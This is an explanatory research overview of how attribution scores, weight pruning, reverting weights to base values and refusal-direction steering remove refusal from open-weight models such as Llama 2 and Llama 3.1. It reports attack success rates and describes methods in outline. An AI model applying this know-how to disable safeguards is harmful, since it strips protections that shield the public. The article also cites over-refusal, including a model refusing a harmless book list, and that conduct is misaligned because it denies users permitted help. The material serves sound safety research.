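# Attribution methods and the removal of safety behaviours from open-weight language models

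## Refusal, open weights and attribution scores

An attribution method scores each part of a neural network by how much it contributes to a given behaviour. Engineers use the scores to shrink networks, and researchers use them to study what each part does. Since about 2024, several research groups have applied these methods to refusal, the trained tendency of chat models to decline requests that look harmful, and have found that a few per cent of a model's weights can account for much of it. The finding matters mostly for open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights, compute the scores and change the parts that score highly.

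### How refusal gets into a model

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and follows instructions unreliably.

Most companies publish little about the steps after that. The Allen Institute for AI publishes nearly everything about its Olmo 3 family, including the data and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finally on long documents. Three further stages turn the base model into one that answers questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example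 answers, preference tuning trains it on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers to new problems. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these three stages, which included refusal training, took about 9 of the 56 days of training.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair harmful requests with written refusals and mix the pairs into ordinary instruction data. Training then lowers the loss, L, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example answer. This makes the refusal a more likely reply to the harmful request. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, refusals amounting to about 5% of the data are often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. The proportion was similar for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model,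 where three collections of safety prompts supplied about 90,000 of the 2.27 million fine-tuning examples, or 4%.

Refusal training tends to make models refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) report in *How I Aligned Your Model* that the chat version of Apertus, a Swiss open model, refused 82.6% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark, while its base model refused 2.1%. In their own training mixture, refusals made up about a tenth of the training signal, and harmless requests with helpful answers made up another 16%. Many of these harmless requests shared a sentence frame with a harmful one and differed only in the nouns. Further training on this mixture lowered the refusal rate on the benchmark's harmless prompts from 82.6% to 27.4%.

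Preference tuning teaches a model to refuse by contrasting a preferred answer with a dispreferred one. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two schemes for doing this. In one, the preferred answer is a refusal written by a person and the dispreferred answer is the fine-tuned model's own reply. The other uses a refusal the model produced under a suitable instruction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three different models by supervised fine-tuning, by fine-tuning on written-out safety reasoning and by preference optimisation, and found that the method changed how the models computed refusal internally. A map of refusal in one chat model is therefore weak evidence about one trained differently.

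Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that models acquire safety largely during instruction tuning and that base models hardly refuse. Their figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 fit this conclusion, with attack success on a multilingual test falling from 19.8% in the base model to 0.8% in the chat model. Their figures for Qwen3.5 fit less well, since its base model already refused 27.9% of harmless benchmark prompts. The essay *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that the base models it covers refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models, and that both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. In two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training had strengthened an existing refusal mechanism. One plausible explanation is that recent pretraining text contains a good deal of chatbot output, including refusals. Chat training therefore makes refusal reliable but does not always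 create it, so a method that examines only the difference between chat and base weights can miss any part of the refusal mechanism that the base model already had.

### Who can change the weights

A user of a hosted model sends text to a company's servers and gets text back, while the weights stay on the servers. The host can filter requests and replies, check who its customers are, watch accounts for misuse and close them. It can also withdraw a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company replaced with the earlier version after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Some hosts sell fine-tuning, which uses a customer's data to alter a copy of the weights, but this happens on the host's machines and under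 whatever checks the host applies.

Downloaded weights are a file of numbers that the user can edit with ordinary software. A developer may ship an input filter with the weights, but the filter is a separate program, and Casper and colleagues call it trivial for anyone who has the model to disable it. There are no account checks, because running the model requires no account. Refusal is therefore the main safeguard that stays with the model, and it is stored in the same file that the user can edit. Casper and colleagues write that a user can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a practical defence can only make this more onerous. Thousands of modified models without refusals already circulate.

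The developer also cannot recall open weights once they are released. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads a month of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and the company cannot do to those copies what it did to GPT-4o. Developers can choose options between a closed service and a public download, such as limiting access to approved researchers or widening the release in steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the choice of release option as a safety measure in its own right because public release is irreversible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the public release of the weights.

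### Weights, activations and units of counting

A modern language model is a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both parts mostly multiply their inputs by matrices of weights. A matrix W turns a list of input numbers x into a list of output numbers y, where each output y_i is the sum of the inputs x_j, each multiplied by its weight W_ij. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the inputs and outputs, called activations, change with every token.

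A row of the matrix contains all the weights that produce one output number. A neuron is one unit inside a layer, with one activation per token. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, refer to "neurons" but score individual weights. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, score rows and also call them neurons, though they warn that other work on "safety neurons" means activation units. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, also count rows but slice one of the feed-forward matrices in the other direction, so "row" means slightly different things in the two papers.

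The difference in scale is large. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Eswar and colleagues report the number of rows, and the other two figures can be calculated from the model's published dimensions.

| Unit | What one unit is | Number in the blocks of Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight entry | One number in a weight matrix | About 7.0 billion |
| Row | The weights that produce one output number | 1,376,256 |
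| Feed-forward neuron | One unit in the middle of a feed-forward part | 458,752 |

Percentages of rows and percentages of weight entries are not directly comparable. Rows vary in length, so 1% of the rows in this model could hold from 0.8% to 2.8% of the weight entries, depending on which rows they are. A selection of 3% of the entries can include some from every row. If two studies use different units, a target reported as 1% in one is not necessarily smaller than a target reported as 3% in the other.

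### Three families of score

The simplest score that involves the model's behaviour uses a gradient. The gradient dL/dw is the slope of the loss with respect to one weight w: how fast L changes as w moves a little. Setting w to zero moves it by its whole value, so multiplying the slope by the weight gives an estimate of the total change in L:

score = |w × dL/dw|

The score is the absolute value of w times the slope, so a weight of 0.5 with a slope of 2 scores 1.0. Wei and colleagues take this formula from a pruning method called SNIP and average it over a set of example prompts and answers. The score concerns refusal when the answers are refusals, and general ability when the examples are ordinary instructions and replies. The method's main advantage is that it takes little computation, since one backward pass through the network yields the slope for every weight at once. However, the absolute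 value discards the direction of the effect, so a weight with a high score may work against the behaviour. The score is also only an estimate, because it assumes that the slope stays constant as w goes to zero, when it may change.

A second family needs no gradient. It multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of the activation that the weight acts on:

score = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

Here ‖X_j‖ is the overall size of input j across the examples, so a large weight scores low if its input is nearly always zero. The best-known version, Wanda, estimates how much the layer's output would change if the weight were removed. It doesn't account for what later layers do with that output, so a weight may score high without affecting whether the model refuses.

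Integrated gradients deal with the bending curve by measuring the slope in many places. The method picks a starting point for an activation h, either zero or the value h₀ that the same activation takes on a contrasting prompt, moves from there to the actual value in small steps, and averages the slopes along the way:

score = (h − h₀) × average of dL/dh along the path

Eswar and colleagues use 16 steps, which takes roughly 16 times as much computation as a single gradient. The scores of all the parts that move along the path add up to the whole change in L between the start and the end, apart from the error from taking finite steps. This property does not guarantee that the scores are correct. Arora and colleagues cite a proof that methods with this property, if they are also linear, can do no better than guessing at how a model would respond to a local change. A related technique, layer-wise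 relevance propagation, passes credit backwards from the output one layer at a time under fixed rules. Later studies of refusal use it alongside integrated gradients.

Attribution methods were first used outside safety research. Engineers who want a smaller or faster model rank its weights and delete those with the lowest scores, hoping that performance won't noticeably suffer. Interpretability researchers look at the highest-scoring parts, hoping to find the set, often called a circuit, that performs some task such as addition or subject-verb agreement. Work on refusal borrows from both. Which end of the ranking a study relies on matters, because a score can be good at finding parts that do nothing but poor at finding the parts that produce a particular behaviour.

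### A score against an ablation

Ablation means removing or neutralising a part of the network and running the model again. This measures the part's effect, which an attribution score only estimates, and the two can disagree badly even in a very small case.

Suppose two parts of a network each detect a harmful request, with outputs a and b, and the model's refusal signal is max(a, b). The model refuses whenever the signal is above 4. If a = 5 and b = 4.9, the signal is 5, so the model refuses.

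We can score a with the gradient formula, using the signal in place of the loss. While a is the larger number, any small change in a changes the signal by the same amount, so the slope is 1 and the score is 5 × 1 = 5. If the score were accurate, setting a to zero would lower the signal by 5, to zero, and the refusal would disappear. The signal actually falls by only 0.1, to max(0, 4.9) = 4.9, and the model still refuses.

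The score for b is just as misleading. Small changes in b have no effect while a is larger, so its slope and score are both 0, and an engineer pruning by score would delete b first. Yet once a is gone, b alone maintains the refusal. The two parts are redundant, meaning that each can do the job, so removing either one has little effect. Ablating one part at a time does not reveal this. Removing both lowers the signal from 5 to 0, but their separate effects, 0.1 for a and 0 for b, add up to only 0.1.

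The other two families also have trouble with this case. Integrated gradients that start from zero for both parts give 5 to a and 0 to b, the same as the plain gradient, because a is larger than b all along the path. If only a moves and b stays at 4.9, the slope is zero until a passes 4.9, so a scores 0.1, the correct answer for removing a alone. The score for a therefore depends on whether b moves too. A score built from weight size and activation size gives 5 to a and 4.9 to b when the weights are 1, so b does get credit, but it would give the same 4.9 to any third part of that size, including one that has to do with spelling.

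Exhaustive ablation is impractical. Testing each row of Llama 3.1 8B separately would take 1,376,256 runs per prompt, and detecting redundancy would require testing combinations of rows. Arora and colleagues point out that a complete causal account of n parts takes 2ⁿ runs, which is more than a million for twenty parts. Researchers therefore use scores to choose a few candidate sets and ablation to test them. Such a test can show that removing a set is enough to change the behaviour, but not that it is the only set that would do so. Eswar and colleagues found that two scoring methods picked largely different rows and that edits based on either choice altered refusal, which suggests that redundancy of some kind is common in real models.

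The threshold in the example matters too. A fall of 0.9 would leave the signal at 4.1 and the model would still refuse, but a fall of 1.1 would end the refusal. Even a perfect estimate of the change in a signal is not enough to predict what the model will do, so experiments also count actual replies.

### Attack success rate and utility

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Studies differ widely in what they count as an answer. Wei and colleagues gave the model 100 harmful instructions and counted a success whenever the reply lacked certain phrases typical of refusals. They tested each altered model under normal use and under two kinds of deliberate manipulation, so each has three attack success rates. Neuwinger and colleagues had another language model judge whether each reply complied in an unsafe way. Arora and colleagues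 used a trained scorer that rates how helpful the reply would be to someone with a harmful purpose.

Phrase matching takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it counts gibberish as compliance. A judge model handles gibberish better but makes other errors. When Neuwinger and colleagues had two other judges re-mark about 2,500 replies to harmful prompts, the new verdicts matched the original ones 71% and 74% of the time. Translating the prompts out of English raised the attack success rate against Apertus by 4.1 points according to the main judge, but lowered it by 1.6 points according to one of the others. A jump from near zero to 90% will still show up under a different judge, but a difference of a few points between two methods may well not, particularly if the results come from different papers.

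Utility scores measure performance on ordinary tasks and help catch models that have stopped refusing because they no longer work. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest refusal scores from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, its safety vanished completely, but its average accuracy on six standard tests also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Three of the tests offer two choices and three offer four, so blind guessing would average about 0.375. The model had stopped refusing because it had lost its general ability to do tasks. Smaller drops on this scale are also more serious than they look, since a fall from 0.58 to 0.50 covers well over a third of the distance to guessing.

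Utility tests alone can also mislead, because a model with its refusals intact passes all of them. Distinguishing a model that has lost refusal from one that is broken or unchanged requires measuring both refusal and utility, and even then the choice of utility test can hide damage. In one comparison by Arora and colleagues, an altered Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.8% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, down from 69.1%, but its score on a test of following written instructions fell from 74.7% to 47.5%.

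## Experiments that remove weights

Most experiments that remove weights build on the 2024 study by Wei and colleagues, who removed refusal from Meta's Llama 2 chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They chose these models because Meta had published their weights and trained them extensively to refuse, which was true of few other models at the time. The difficulty was to remove refusal without badly damaging the models' other abilities.

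### Separating refusal from ordinary ability

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to understand it, recognise that it is harmful, and write a reply that declines. The weights that interpret and produce sentences get high refusal scores because they contribute to every refusal, but they also contribute to every other reply. Removing the highest-scoring weights therefore cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 0.58 to about 0.35. Wei and colleagues got the same result with the gradient score and with the score built from weight and activation sizes. They attribute the loss of refusals to the damaged model no longer being able to write grammatical text.

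They therefore scored every weight twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions and answers, and removed only those that mattered for refusal but comparatively little for anything else. Removing these weights, which made up less than 3% of the weight entries, raised the attack success rate in normal use from 0 to above 90%. The rate came close to 100% under two kinds of deliberate manipulation. Average accuracy stayed above 0.5. The 13-billion-parameter model behaved in much the same way.

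When less than 1% of the entries were removed, the models still refused most harmful requests in normal use, with attack success typically below 30%, and accuracy stayed above 0.53. Under manipulation, however, they answered nearly all harmful requests. A safety test that used only plain requests would have rated these models as somewhat weakened, even though they had almost no resistance to manipulation left.

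Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment, removing components of each weight matrix instead of single entries. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of components, each of which detects one pattern in the input and adds one pattern to the output. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of components needed, which is at most 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter model. They subtracted fewer than 100 components from each matrix, or about 2.5% of the total, choosing ones that mattered for refusals and had little to do with ordinary answers. After one such edit, attack success rates were 71% in normal use and 97% and 91% under manipulation, and accuracy was still 0.58. Compared with removing single entries, this edit left more refusals in place in normal use but caused no measurable loss of accuracy on the six tests.

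The two percentages measure different things. Deleting 3% of the entries leaves the other 97% unchanged. Subtracting a few components changes almost every entry in the matrix slightly, and this change counts as small only because it takes few numbers to describe. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a change of rank 100 takes about 5% as many numbers as the matrix itself. Popular fine-tuning methods that use little compute also make low-rank changes. Wei and colleagues suggest that a little fine-tuning may be able to undo refusal partly because refusal depends on a small part of the model, although freezing the weights they had identified did not prevent this.

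Other comparisons suggest that the scores are informative. Removing 10% of the weights at random pushed the smaller model's accuracy below 0.5 and also weakened its safety, so general damage reduces refusal too. Removing the weights with the lowest refusal scores left accuracy largely stable and slightly improved resistance to one of the manipulations. Results for the 13-billion-parameter model were mixed, with the gradient score again giving a slight improvement but the other score making resistance worse. Attention heads that were good at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones were poorer targets for removal than the separated weights.

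Later papers often summarise these results as a single range. According to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), numerous studies have found that removing 1 to 5% of neurons can substantially degrade safety with little effect on general ability. The range fairly indicates how small the edits are, but it mixes units, because Wei and colleagues removed 3% of weight entries, not neurons.

### Returning weights to their base values

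Setting a weight to zero discards everything it did, including whatever it had learned in pretraining. Arora and colleagues used an ablation that should do less collateral damage. They compared a chat model with its own base model and put selected weights back to their base values, which undoes only what the later training had added. For a single weight w, the possible settings lie on a line between the two models:

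w = w_base + α × (w_chat − w_base)

The weight keeps its chat-model value when α is 1 and returns to its base-model value when α is 0. The experiment requires both models, which Meta publishes.

Their method learns its scores, whereas the methods described so far calculate them from a formula. Each row of weights has a score, and the scores determine which rows keep their chat values in a mixture of the two models. Each training step runs the mixture, rates the outcome and adjusts the scores. The number of rows that keep their chat values changes randomly between steps, so the ranking has to work for both small and large selections. Each selection contains all the smaller ones, which is why the method is named Matryoshka, after the nested Russian dolls. Refusal has no single correct reply to compare with, so the researchers used reinforcement learning, with an automatic scorer rating the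 replies.

They tested the result on two sets of harmful requests and three tests of ability. SORRY-Bench measures the percentage of harmful requests the model complies with. StrongREJECT rates how much real help the replies offer, here on a scale from 0 to 100. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise written instructions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

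| Version of the model | Weights changed | SORRY-Bench | StrongREJECT | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, unaltered | none | 27.1 | 2.6 | 81.0 | 74.7 | 69.1 |
| Rows chosen by learned scores, returned to base | 1.0% | 99.3 | 84.0 | 79.5 | 71.7 | 69.5 |
| Rows chosen by gradient scores, returned to base | 1.0% | 95.8 | 59.5 | 76.5 | 47.5 | 67.8 |
| Broad edit computed from activations | 27.6% | 96.4 | 68.6 | 81.5 | 76.2 | 68.6 |
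| Broad edit by further training | 50.6% | 92.9 | 71.5 | 83.5 | 71.5 | 67.8 |
| Base model, prompted to act as an assistant | not applicable | 86.2 | 52.7 | 4.0 | 27.5 | 67.6 |

Returning 1% of the weights to their base values raised compliance on SORRY-Bench from 27.1% to 99.3%. The model lost 1.5 points on GSM8K and 3 on IFEval. The margin of error is about 2.8 points for each GSM8K score and 1.9 for each IFEval score, so both losses could be chance, but a real loss of a few points is also possible.

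The gradient scores provide the most informative comparison in the table. They come from a variant of integrated gradients that samples the slope at random points between the two models. The gradient and learned selections changed the same number of weights and made the same change to each, so the difference in outcome comes from which rows each method picked. Both removed nearly all refusals, but the gradient selection cut the IFEval score to 47.5, while the learned selection cut it only to 71.7. It seems fairly easy to disable refusal by changing a hundredth of the weights, but much harder to choose those weights so that little else is disabled.

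Arora and colleagues also reverted 2% of the weights in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, where the rows selected by gradient scores again did more damage to GSM8K performance. Reverting the rows selected by the learned scores raised SORRY-Bench compliance from 24.7% to 99.6% and lowered GSM8K only from 29.5 to 28.5. With the gradient scores, compliance reached 98.4% but GSM8K fell to 10.5. The selected rows were spread fairly evenly through this model, with slightly fewer in the early layers, while the selection in the 8-billion-parameter model was more concentrated.

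The base model, shown in the last row of the table, complied with 86.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests when given a prompt that makes it act as an assistant. Returning 1% of the weights to their base values therefore produced more compliance than returning all of them. Base models sometimes refuse requests even without chat training, and the Llama 3.1 base model may be doing so here. It is also bad at answering as an assistant, scoring 4.0 on GSM8K. The edited model kept the ability to follow instructions that it gained from chat training but lost the refusals it learned there. As the researchers returned more of the weights to their base values, GSM8K scores held up over a wide range and then dropped steeply.

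### Comparison with broad edits

The two broad edits in the table changed 27.6% and 50.6% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and removed refusals about as well as the 1% edit did. The edited models scored 96.4% and 92.9% on SORRY-Bench. The edits did little harm to the model's abilities, and one edited model scored slightly above the unaltered chat model on GSM8K and IFEval.

The 1% edit has a larger lead on StrongREJECT, scoring 84.0 against 68.6 and 71.5, but the test favours it. The scorer that marks StrongREJECT also supplied the training signal for the learned scores, though on different questions. The edit computed from activations did not use that scorer. SORRY-Bench is the fairer comparison because none of the edits used its requests for training, and there the 1% edit leads by 3 to 6 points.

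So attribution does not appear to help much if someone only wants to remove refusals. Cruder methods already do that, and a person who runs the edited model has no particular reason to care whether 1% or 50% of the weights have changed. The small edit is useful as evidence about the model. If editing 1% of the weights can remove refusal and leave mathematical ability intact, chat training has not tied refusal very closely to the other abilities it taught. A broad edit cannot show this, because most of the weights it changes may be irrelevant.

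The percentages also measure only how many weights changed, not by how much. Large changes to 1% of the weights could add up to more than small changes to half of them.

### What a successful removal establishes

A successful removal shows that losing one set of weights is enough to disable refusal in that model. The experiment does not support the further claims that refusal is stored in those weights or that they are the model's safety weights.

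Suppose a model's refusal signal is d × g, where d measures how harmful a request looks and g measures how strongly the model turns that impression into a refusal. The model refuses whenever the signal is above 4. If d = 3 and g = 2, the signal is 6 and the model refuses. Setting either d or g to zero ends the refusal. One research team could find the weights that compute d and another could find those that compute g, with no weights in common, and both would correctly report that removing their weights ends the refusal. But either team would be wrong to conclude that it had found the place where refusal happens.

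In this example the parts work in series, so losing any one of them makes the whole system fail. Parts can also work in parallel, like the two redundant detectors in the earlier example. If removing a small set of weights ends refusal, that result alone can't show whether the set is a single step that every refusal passes through or contains a piece of each of several parallel routes.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted the 2024 scoring method to the opposite task, removing a model's ability to produce harmful answers even after its refusals have been bypassed. In models of up to 32 billion parameters, pruning about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the parameters sharply reduced harmful answers. Pruning the weights ranked next, or a random set of similar magnitude, did not have the same effect. Orgad and colleagues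 state explicitly that this shows the weights are necessary for the behaviour, but not that they are sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights collapses. Most of the weights a model uses to produce a harmful answer are ones it needs to produce any answer.

Their follow-up tests are also evidence against the idea of storage. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. The pruning had interrupted the behaviour without erasing the knowledge behind it. The same could well be true of refusal, so a model that has stopped refusing may still represent a request as harmful without acting on that representation.

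#### Different searches find different weights

If refusal had a definite location, separate searches should converge on it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this directly. They applied the scores that Wei and colleagues had used to ten different collections of harmful requests and compared the ten resulting sets of weights. Their measure of overlap is the number of weights that all ten sets contain, divided by the number that at least one set contains:

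overlap = |S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S₁₀| / |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ S₁₀|

For the gradient score on the two Llama 2 chat models, the overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the size of the sets. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.24 after the researchers excluded from the sets the weights that ordinary tasks need. The second range is the relevant one for removal experiments, which target the remaining weights. The score built from weight and activation sizes gave more stable sets, with overlaps of 0.55 to 0.72 before the exclusion and 0.25 to 0.35 after it.

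The measure is strict, because a weight that nine of the ten searches find still counts as a disagreement, and adding more searches can only lower the figure. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common, so even an overlap of 0.15 is far above chance. The searches apparently share a core set of weights and differ considerably on the rest. Some of the difference comes from the requests themselves, because with the 2024 scores, collections on similar kinds of harm tended to produce more similar sets. Li and colleagues did not establish how differences in overlap relate to differences in behaviour, and they present their result as a finding about consistency that does not refute the earlier demonstrations of removal. Their possible explanations include a refusal mechanism that depends on the input, a region with no sharp boundary, and compensation by other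 parts of the network.

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched the feed-forward parts of three base models, which already refused some harmful requests, for sets of rows that could produce refusals on their own and without which the model would comply. Each set contained less than 1% of the rows. Removing it raised attack success from 48.4% to 91.2% in Llama 3 8B, from 32.7% to 88.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 42.1% to 88.1% in Mistral 7B. Removing the same number of rows at random had a much smaller effect, which rules out general damage as the main cause.

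The reverse experiment switched off every feed-forward row outside the set. The remaining network refused 100% of the harmful requests in a collection that the search had not used. This is stronger evidence than removal usually provides, but a network that refuses every request would also score 100%. The result shows that the set can produce refusals, but not whether it can produce them only when they are warranted.

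When Yu and colleagues repeated the search several times on the same version of Llama 3 8B, the sets they found had an average overlap of 0.26. Two sets of equal size with this overlap share about 41% of their members. The researchers conclude that the network implements refusal redundantly. A truly redundant second set should keep the model refusing after the first is deleted, yet refusals almost disappeared. This may be because deleting one set also deletes about two fifths of the other, and what remains may no longer work. If so, real models combine the two arrangements, with several partly separate routes that run through some of the same rows.

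The sets also changed during training. Yu and colleagues followed one set as they trained Llama 3 8B to refuse, starting each new search from the previous result. The overlap between one saved version and the next was 98% at first and had dropped to 78% after 20 versions. A list of the rows that matter for refusal therefore describes one version of one model and becomes less accurate with further training.

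### Weak points in the measurements

The first removal results depended on phrase matching, which counts gibberish as compliance. *REFLECTOR* (2026) points out that it also counts refusals in unusual words as compliance. Miscounting gibberish matters more for removal experiments than for most others, since deleting weights can easily make a model incoherent. When Orgad and colleagues removed both the refusals and the weights that supported harmful answers, the model often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, so phrase matching would record the model as fully compliant.

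Better scorers reduce the problem but do not remove it. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automatic evaluators with human judgements of the same replies. On a set of 400 replies, the best evaluator agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, and StrongREJECT came second with 89.5%. On a harder set with no outright refusals, humans agreed with only 64.7% of the successes that one evaluator reported. The replies came from intact models attacked through their prompts, so the error rates for damaged models could differ. Mu also tested a version of StrongREJECT that uses a general-purpose judge with a written marking scheme, while Arora and colleagues used a small model trained for the purpose.

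Judge models can also undercount compliance. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports that every general judge model it tested with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so. One of them agreed with a much stronger judge on nearly four fifths of the replies, but understated how often attacks succeeded by a factor of more than twenty because it classified compliant answers as evasive. A removal study that used such a judge could wrongly report that refusals had survived.

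These problems make the exact percentages doubtful, particularly the 2024 figure of over 90%, but they do not overturn the main result. Arora and colleagues used scorers that assess the content of a reply, and StrongREJECT gives a low mark to a reply that doesn't refuse but offers nothing useful. Their edited model's score still rose from 2.6 to 84.0. An incoherent model would be unlikely to score that high, and it would not have solved 79.5% of the mathematics problems.

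The six utility tests of 2024 were similarly lenient. A model with an accuracy just above 0.5 could have lost substantial ability, because guessing alone would earn much of that score. In all six tests, the model also chooses between given answers, which it can do reasonably well even when it can no longer write a coherent page. The low-rank edit's accuracy of 0.58 is high enough to meet the first objection, but the second still applies.

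Instruction following seems to be the ability most worth checking. It declined most when Arora and colleagues used gradient scores on Llama 3.1 8B, and again when Orgad and colleagues tested their pruned models on 17 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instructions. Part of the decline in Orgad and colleagues' tests came from new refusals of harmless requests, so a lower score does not always mean a less able model. Some early claims of "little impact" on ability are based only on multiple-choice accuracy and probably understate the loss.

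The range of models is also narrow. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models from 2024. The largest model from which Wei or Arora and their colleagues removed refusals had 13 billion parameters. Orgad and colleagues, who pruned away refusals as one of their routine test conditions, extended the evidence to 32 billion, which is still far smaller than an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b. Arora and colleagues had to remove 2% of the weights in their 1-billion-parameter model and 1% in their 8-billion-parameter model. Two models are too few to establish that refusal takes up a smaller share of larger models, and these two differ in more than size.

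Differences in training may matter more than size. Orgad and colleagues examined successive versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and found that harmful answering became easier to separate from ordinary ability as training progressed, especially after preference tuning. A version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions, but without explicit safety training, showed no such separation once its refusals were gone. These experiments concern harmful answers rather than refusals, but they suggest that how cleanly a behaviour can be removed depends partly on how the model was trained. The figure of 1% for Llama 3.1 8B may therefore reflect Meta's training methods as much as any general property of refusal.

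## Experiments that change activations

Researchers can also change a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. This lets them strengthen or remove a signal and compare the same model with and without the change. Most of this work concerns the residual stream, the list of numbers that a model keeps for each token. Every block reads from this list and adds its results to it.

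### A behaviour as a direction

The list has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and 5,120 in the 14-billion version. If it had only two, every prompt would be a point on a sheet of graph paper. Suppose a harmful request lands at (5, 5) and a harmless one at (2, −1). A direction is an arrow of length 1 on the same sheet, such as (0.8, 0.6). The distance that a point h lies along this arrow is its component:

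component = 0.8 × h₁ + 0.6 × h₂

The component is 7 for the harmful request and 1 for the harmless one. If the rest of the network produces a refusal whenever the component is above 4, refusal corresponds to this direction. Neither coordinate alone determines whether the model refuses. For example, a point at (5, −2) has the same first coordinate as the harmful request, but its component is only 2.8, so the model would answer.

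Suppressing the direction moves a point back along the arrow until its component is zero. The harmful request moves to (−0.6, 0.8) and the harmless one to (1.2, −1.6). The model no longer refuses, but the two points still differ, so information at right angles to the arrow remains. Adding the direction moves a point forward along the arrow. Adding six units moves the harmless request to (6.8, 2.6), where its component is 7 and the model refuses it.

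### Suppressing and adding one direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model's activations, they found one direction that largely controlled whether the model refused. When they suppressed it and gave the models 100 harmful requests, the models largely stopped refusing. The researchers checked the replies for typical refusal phrases and used a separate safety classifier to judge whether the content was harmful, which helps avoid counting gibberish as compliance.

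They then added the direction while the models processed harmless requests, and the models began refusing them. In an example from the group's earlier forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Gemma 7B refused to list five books on machine learning, saying a list would be "unethical and potentially harmful".

Suppression barely changed scores on most standard tests of other abilities, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later measured this loss in seven models and found drops of 3 to 8 points. A more precisely chosen direction reduced the loss by 40% on average, so some of the damage came from the choice of direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

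The suppression test and the addition test each help to address a weakness in the other. If refusals stop when the direction is suppressed, the model may only have lost the ability to read the request properly. Adding the direction can force a refusal even if the model doesn't normally use it to refuse, just as an artificial push towards the word "sorry" would. If the same direction passes both tests, ordinary refusals depend on it and increasing it is enough to cause one. Removing weights tests only whether refusals depend on what was removed.

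Even together, the tests do not show what the direction represents, or that it is the only one that controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction for convenience, and they acknowledge in their forum post that it may represent harm, danger or something with no human name.

### Safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, tried to restore safe behaviour instead of removing it. They took the base versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters, and trained them to follow instructions. They then trained them further on preference data about harmlessness, which gave one version of each model from before safety training and one from after it. Each feed-forward neuron got a score for how much its activation differed between the two versions on the same text:

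score = √(average of (a_before − a_after)²)

This score measures only change, so it can identify candidate neurons but can't show that they affect refusal. To test them, the researchers ran both versions of the model side by side. At every token, they copied the activations of the highest-scoring neurons from the safety-trained version into the earlier one, which then generated the next token.

Researchers copied the activations of 20,000 neurons, or 5.7% of the total in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. A separate model scored the replies for harm, with lower scores meaning safer replies. Llama 2's score fell from −2.4 to −12.0, slightly better than the safety-trained version's −11.8. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by at most 0.1 in the instruction-trained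 models.

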